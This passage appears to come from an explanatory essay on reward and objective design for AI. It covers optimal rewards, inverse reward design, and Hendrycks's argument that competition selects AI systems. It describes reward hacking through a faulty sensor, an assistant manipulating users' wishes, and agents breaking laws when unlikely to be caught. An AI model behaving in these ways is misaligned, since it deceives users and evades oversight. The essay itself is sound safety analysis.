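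Choosing an objective is also harder if the system can change its context. An assistant scored on how well it satisfies people's wishes might persuade them to wish for whatever is easiest to provide, much as the rich-soil plants changed the soil in which they and their rivals competed. The designer has to decide whether to count the wishes people had before or after the persuasion.

### What "optimal" could mean for an objective function

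These examples assume that somebody already knows which outcomes are good. Without that, it is hard to say what would make one objective function better than another. Suppose a news service can train its recommendation system to maximise either clicks or readers' scores on a quiz about current events. The two resulting policies have these effects:

| | Clicks per 100 readers | Average quiz score |
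|---|---|---|
| System trained on clicks | 90 | 30% |
| System trained on quiz scores | 50 | 70% |

Clicks and quiz scores are each the better objective function when judged by their own measure. Choosing between them therefore requires another standard, such as what the readers or the owners of the service want.

"The optimal objective function" has no definite meaning until someone says what it should be optimal for. Choosing the function that a system can satisfy most completely would always favor one that gives every outcome full marks, which a system could satisfy by doing nothing. Comparing total scores doesn't work either, because multiplying a function by ten raises every score without changing which outcome it ranks first.

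### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into an exact question by adding the missing standard. They start with an evaluator's score $F$, which they call a fitness function, and a probability distribution over environments. They also fix the learner $A$, including its method of learning, and the set $R_A$ of rewards it could have. The optimal reward is

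$$r_A^* = \underset{r \in R_A}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_E\,[F(h)],$$

where $h$ is everything that happens when $A$ learns in environment $E$ using reward $r$. In words, a researcher tries each possible reward, lets the learner live with it in many environments, and keeps the one that gives the highest average score by the evaluator's standard.

The obvious reward is the evaluator's score. Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal scored a point for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking scored nothing, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The food and water locations varied between lifetimes but not within them.

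The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, the animal ate more under this reward than under any reward based on hunger alone. Every reward that outperformed the best hunger-only one gave a lower value to being hungry and thirsty than to being only hungry. The size of the thirst penalty mattered, and 0.04 worked best. Some rewards kept the animal free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too little.

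Water mattered in every environment, so the best reward depended on thirst. The water's location varied, so the animal had to learn a new route in each lifetime. The same reward therefore led to a different policy in each environment.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that giving a system a reward that differs from the designer's own goal can compensate for the limits of real systems, such as poor memory or an inability to plan far ahead. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. When it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see a worm only when it reached that spot, and its model of the world did not track where it had already looked.

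| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward is the designer's score (worms eaten) | 0.0086 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The designer's goal was the same in every row of the table. Rewarding the bird only for eating produced about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than moving at random. The best reward gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. This encouraged the bird to keep searching, which partly made up for its poor memory.

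In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The best reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, rewarding it only for eating worked perfectly. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a system without limits would never need a reward different from the designer's goal. If so, the best reward depends on the learner as well as the goal and the environments, and a designer may have to change it when the learner improves.

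A reward tuned for one environment can still work well in another. Sorg and colleagues built one grid with a dark room where the bird could not tell exactly where it was, and another with a fan that blew it off course. With the reward tuned for the dark room, the bird ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the windy grid, compared with 80.6 with the reward tuned there. A bird rewarded only for eating got 33.5. Both environments had a place where the bird's predictions failed, and both rewards taught it to avoid such places. The result is therefore evidence only that a reward can transfer between similar problems.

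Rewards for exploring can also distract a system from its task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which a system rewarded for novelty stays near a source of random changes, such as a television showing static. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, systems rewarded for finding unfamiliar situations similarly sought out danger, a behavior researchers called "dancing with skulls".

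### Treating a reward as evidence

Singh and colleagues' method requires an evaluator's score, but people often cannot write down everything they care about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. Mathewson (2024) argues in *The Reward Problem* that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if someone must define a reward for each new environment before a system can act in it.

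"Inverse Reward Design" uses as its main example a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects it to encounter only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava. If the robot comes across lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive straight through it.

In inverse reward design, the robot asks which true rewards could have led Alice to write the one it was given. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the written reward, $w$ a possible true reward and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. The robot calculates

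$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M})\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability, before seeing $\tilde{w}$, that $w$ is the true reward. The other term on the right is the probability that Alice would have written $\tilde{w}$ if $w$ were what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that this probability is higher when $\tilde{w}$ leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores well under $w$.

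There was no lava in training, so Alice's choice of written reward fits equally well with a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it. The robot has learned how she feels about grass but not about lava. Like a fitness value, a written reward is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions it refers to.

Uncertainty alone may not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and can take either eight steps on dirt or four steps that cross one patch of lava. It assigns equal probability to the lava being worth −20, 0 or +20 points.

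| | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight steps on dirt | −8 | **−8** |
| Four steps, one across lava | **−4** | −24 |

A robot that maximises its average score crosses the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out, while one that maximises its worst possible score goes around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this cautious planning on maps where lava covered about 5% of the ground. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than a literal one, even when the designer had not given it a lava detector. The task was harder when the robot first sorted the ground into familiar categories, because it could mistake lava for the target.

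One experiment tested a form of reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in its reward. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava if that reward relied on the wrong sensor. A more cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

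However, the same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar object that was valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method also assumes that the robot's list of possible rewards includes one close to the true reward, and that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be important.

A designer can also supply more evidence by writing a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats these rewards as independent evidence about the same true reward. Alice could write one reward for gardens and another for kitchens instead of finding a single formula that works in both. Together, they might provide evidence about grass, dirt, tiles and rugs, but they would still provide none about lava.

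### Evolutionary success as a goal

Both methods depend on what some person wants. Making evolutionary success the objective would not remove this dependence, because someone would still have to decide what counts as success. Selection favours whatever spreads, regardless of anyone's opinion, but that does not make spreading the right goal for an AI system. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and uses this definition to predict which systems will spread, not to recommend spreading as a goal.

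Which species is most successful depends on the measure. *Pelagibacter*, a marine bacterium with about $10^{28}$ cells, may have the most individuals. Trees have far more total mass, and humans arguably control the most energy if fuel and electricity are included. An AI system's success could likewise be measured by the number of copies of its program, the number of people using it, or the number of later systems that imitate it. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Edge adds to Chrome's success if the measure includes imitation, but it is a rival if the measure is users alone.

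The objective would also need to specify whether the system should maximise its absolute or relative fitness. Suppose 100 copies of one system compete with 100 copies of another. A plan that leaves 80 copies of the first and 20 of the second raises the first system's share from 50% to 80% but reduces its number of copies. A system maximising relative fitness would adopt this plan, while one maximising absolute fitness would reject it.

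Evolutionary theory does not settle which objective function to choose. The blog post *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* questions whether natural selection generally favours relative fitness. A commenter replies that biologists first derived the mathematics using absolute fitness, and that relative fitness is just a convenient way to rewrite it when the population size is constant. Both measures can help describe selection, but that does not make either a goal worth pursuing.

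Even a precise version of this goal might have little to do with what people care about. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) imagines people being offered the chance to be killed and replaced by something that uses their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about spreading their genes would accept. Most people would presumably refuse, which is good evidence that they do not judge a good life by genetic success. An AI system that aimed only to spread would help its users only when doing so led to more copies of itself. Selection can also make a whole population worse off, as when hawks spread among doves.

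### Competition selects AI systems whatever their designers intend

Hendrycks argues that evolutionary pressures could shape AI systems even if nobody gives them evolutionary success as a goal. He relies on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the systems must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. AI systems could easily meet all three, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that sell.

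The second step is that competition will favour systems with harmful traits. Hendrycks compares a system instructed not to break the law with one instructed not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will generally perform better. He also points out that a product may spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful. Careful designers may build systems that do neither kind of harm, but if less careful designers' systems do better in the market, those systems will spread.

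This is a separate problem from choosing the wrong reward. Alice's robot could do exactly what she wants and still lose its place in the market to a rival's robot. Better reward design helps make the robot do what she wants, but it does not guarantee that anyone will buy it.

Lewontin's conditions imply that selection can happen, but which traits it favours depends on the environment. Suppose AI agents that always obey the law earn 100 in each business cycle, while agents that break it when they seem unlikely to get caught earn 110. If each type expands in proportion to its earnings, the second type's share rises from 50% to about 72% after ten cycles. Now suppose enforcement improves, so that inspectors catch a fifth of the lawbreaking agents in each cycle and fine their owners 60. The lawbreakers then earn an average of $110 - 12 = 98$, less than the law-abiding agents, and starting again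 from 50%, their share falls to about 45% after ten cycles.

Hendrycks accepts that the outcome depends on conditions like these, and recommends institutions that encourage cooperation as well as safer designs. But he doubts that current incentives will be enough, because companies and countries that refuse to hand decisions to AI systems may lose to those that do. Powerful systems might also weaken the institutions that restrain them, which would change the environment that selects them. His argument gives a reason to worry about competition, but the strength and direction of the pressure depend on particular markets and laws.

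His conclusion that selection favours "selfish" AI systems also depends on a broad definition of selfishness. It covers any behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, even if the system has no selfish intentions. He counts as selfish many cases in which a system automates a task and leaves someone without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also includes helping people to build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. These are real harms, but the spread of such behaviour does not necessarily show that systems are becoming deceptive or power-seeking.

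### Whether humans failed to adopt evolution's goal

Some people also cite human evolution to argue that training an AI system for one thing might produce a system that wants another. They reason that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which includes relatives' reproduction as well as one's own, yet humans pursue art, friendship and good food at the expense of having more descendants.

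Commenting on So8res's post, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that inclusive genetic fitness is underdefined. It might refer only to genomes, or to any pattern of information that resembles a person's own. For most of human history, people who passed on one also passed on the other, so that history fits both definitions. If people could move their children's minds into computers, those minds would count only under the second definition. In the same way, the mouse's training was consistent with both "reach the cheese" and "reach the top right corner".

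So8res agrees that evolution cannot literally want anything, but does not find this reassuring. If people feel no duty to follow evolution's supposed wishes because those wishes are unclear, an AI system might dismiss human wishes for the same reason.

Other critics deny that evolution had a single goal that humans could fail to meet. In their view, evolution selects for particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. In England, for example, it favoured pale peppered moths, then dark ones when factory soot made them better camouflaged, then pale ones again after the air became cleaner. They find this description more informative than saying that evolution always aimed at fitness.

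These critics also argue that evolution selected people for caring about their children, enjoying food and being curious, and that people have kept all three traits. They add that engineers can use the same criterion throughout training, whereas changing environments kept altering which traits evolution favoured. An AI system might therefore keep the values it was trained to have more reliably than the analogy suggests.

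Supporters of the analogy reply that it requires only a gap between what a process selects for and what its products pursue, whether or not evolution had a goal. A man could have hundreds of children with little effort by donating sperm, but few men are eager to do so. Desires for sex and family usually led to descendants in the past, and they have lasted, but they do not drive people to use every new way of reproducing. The mouse shows the same kind of gap, even though its training had a fixed and clearly defined reward.

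The reply succeeds for this limited claim, which is compatible with the critics' account. People can keep the traits that evolution selected and still behave in ways that leave fewer descendants in a new environment. Similarly, a high reward during training does not guarantee that an AI system will behave well afterwards. This argument does not show that a trained system's values will usually be far from what its designers intended.

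So8res makes the stronger claim that if an AI system valued goodness only in the way humans value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He argues that small differences in values can lead to very different results when a powerful system pushes them to extremes. Turner doubts this. He imagines a copy of himself that also values coffee at $40 a month, and asks whether the two would be badly misaligned.

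How an AI system divides its resources depends partly on how it values having more of something it already has. Suppose a system divides a fixed budget between human welfare, with a weight of 0.9, and a project of its own, with a weight of 1. If each extra unit of spending on a goal adds as much value as the last, the system spends everything on its project. If the value of each goal instead rises with the logarithm of the spending on it, the system spends about 47% of the budget on human welfare, with the same weights. Human evolution gives little evidence about which kind of values an AI system would have.
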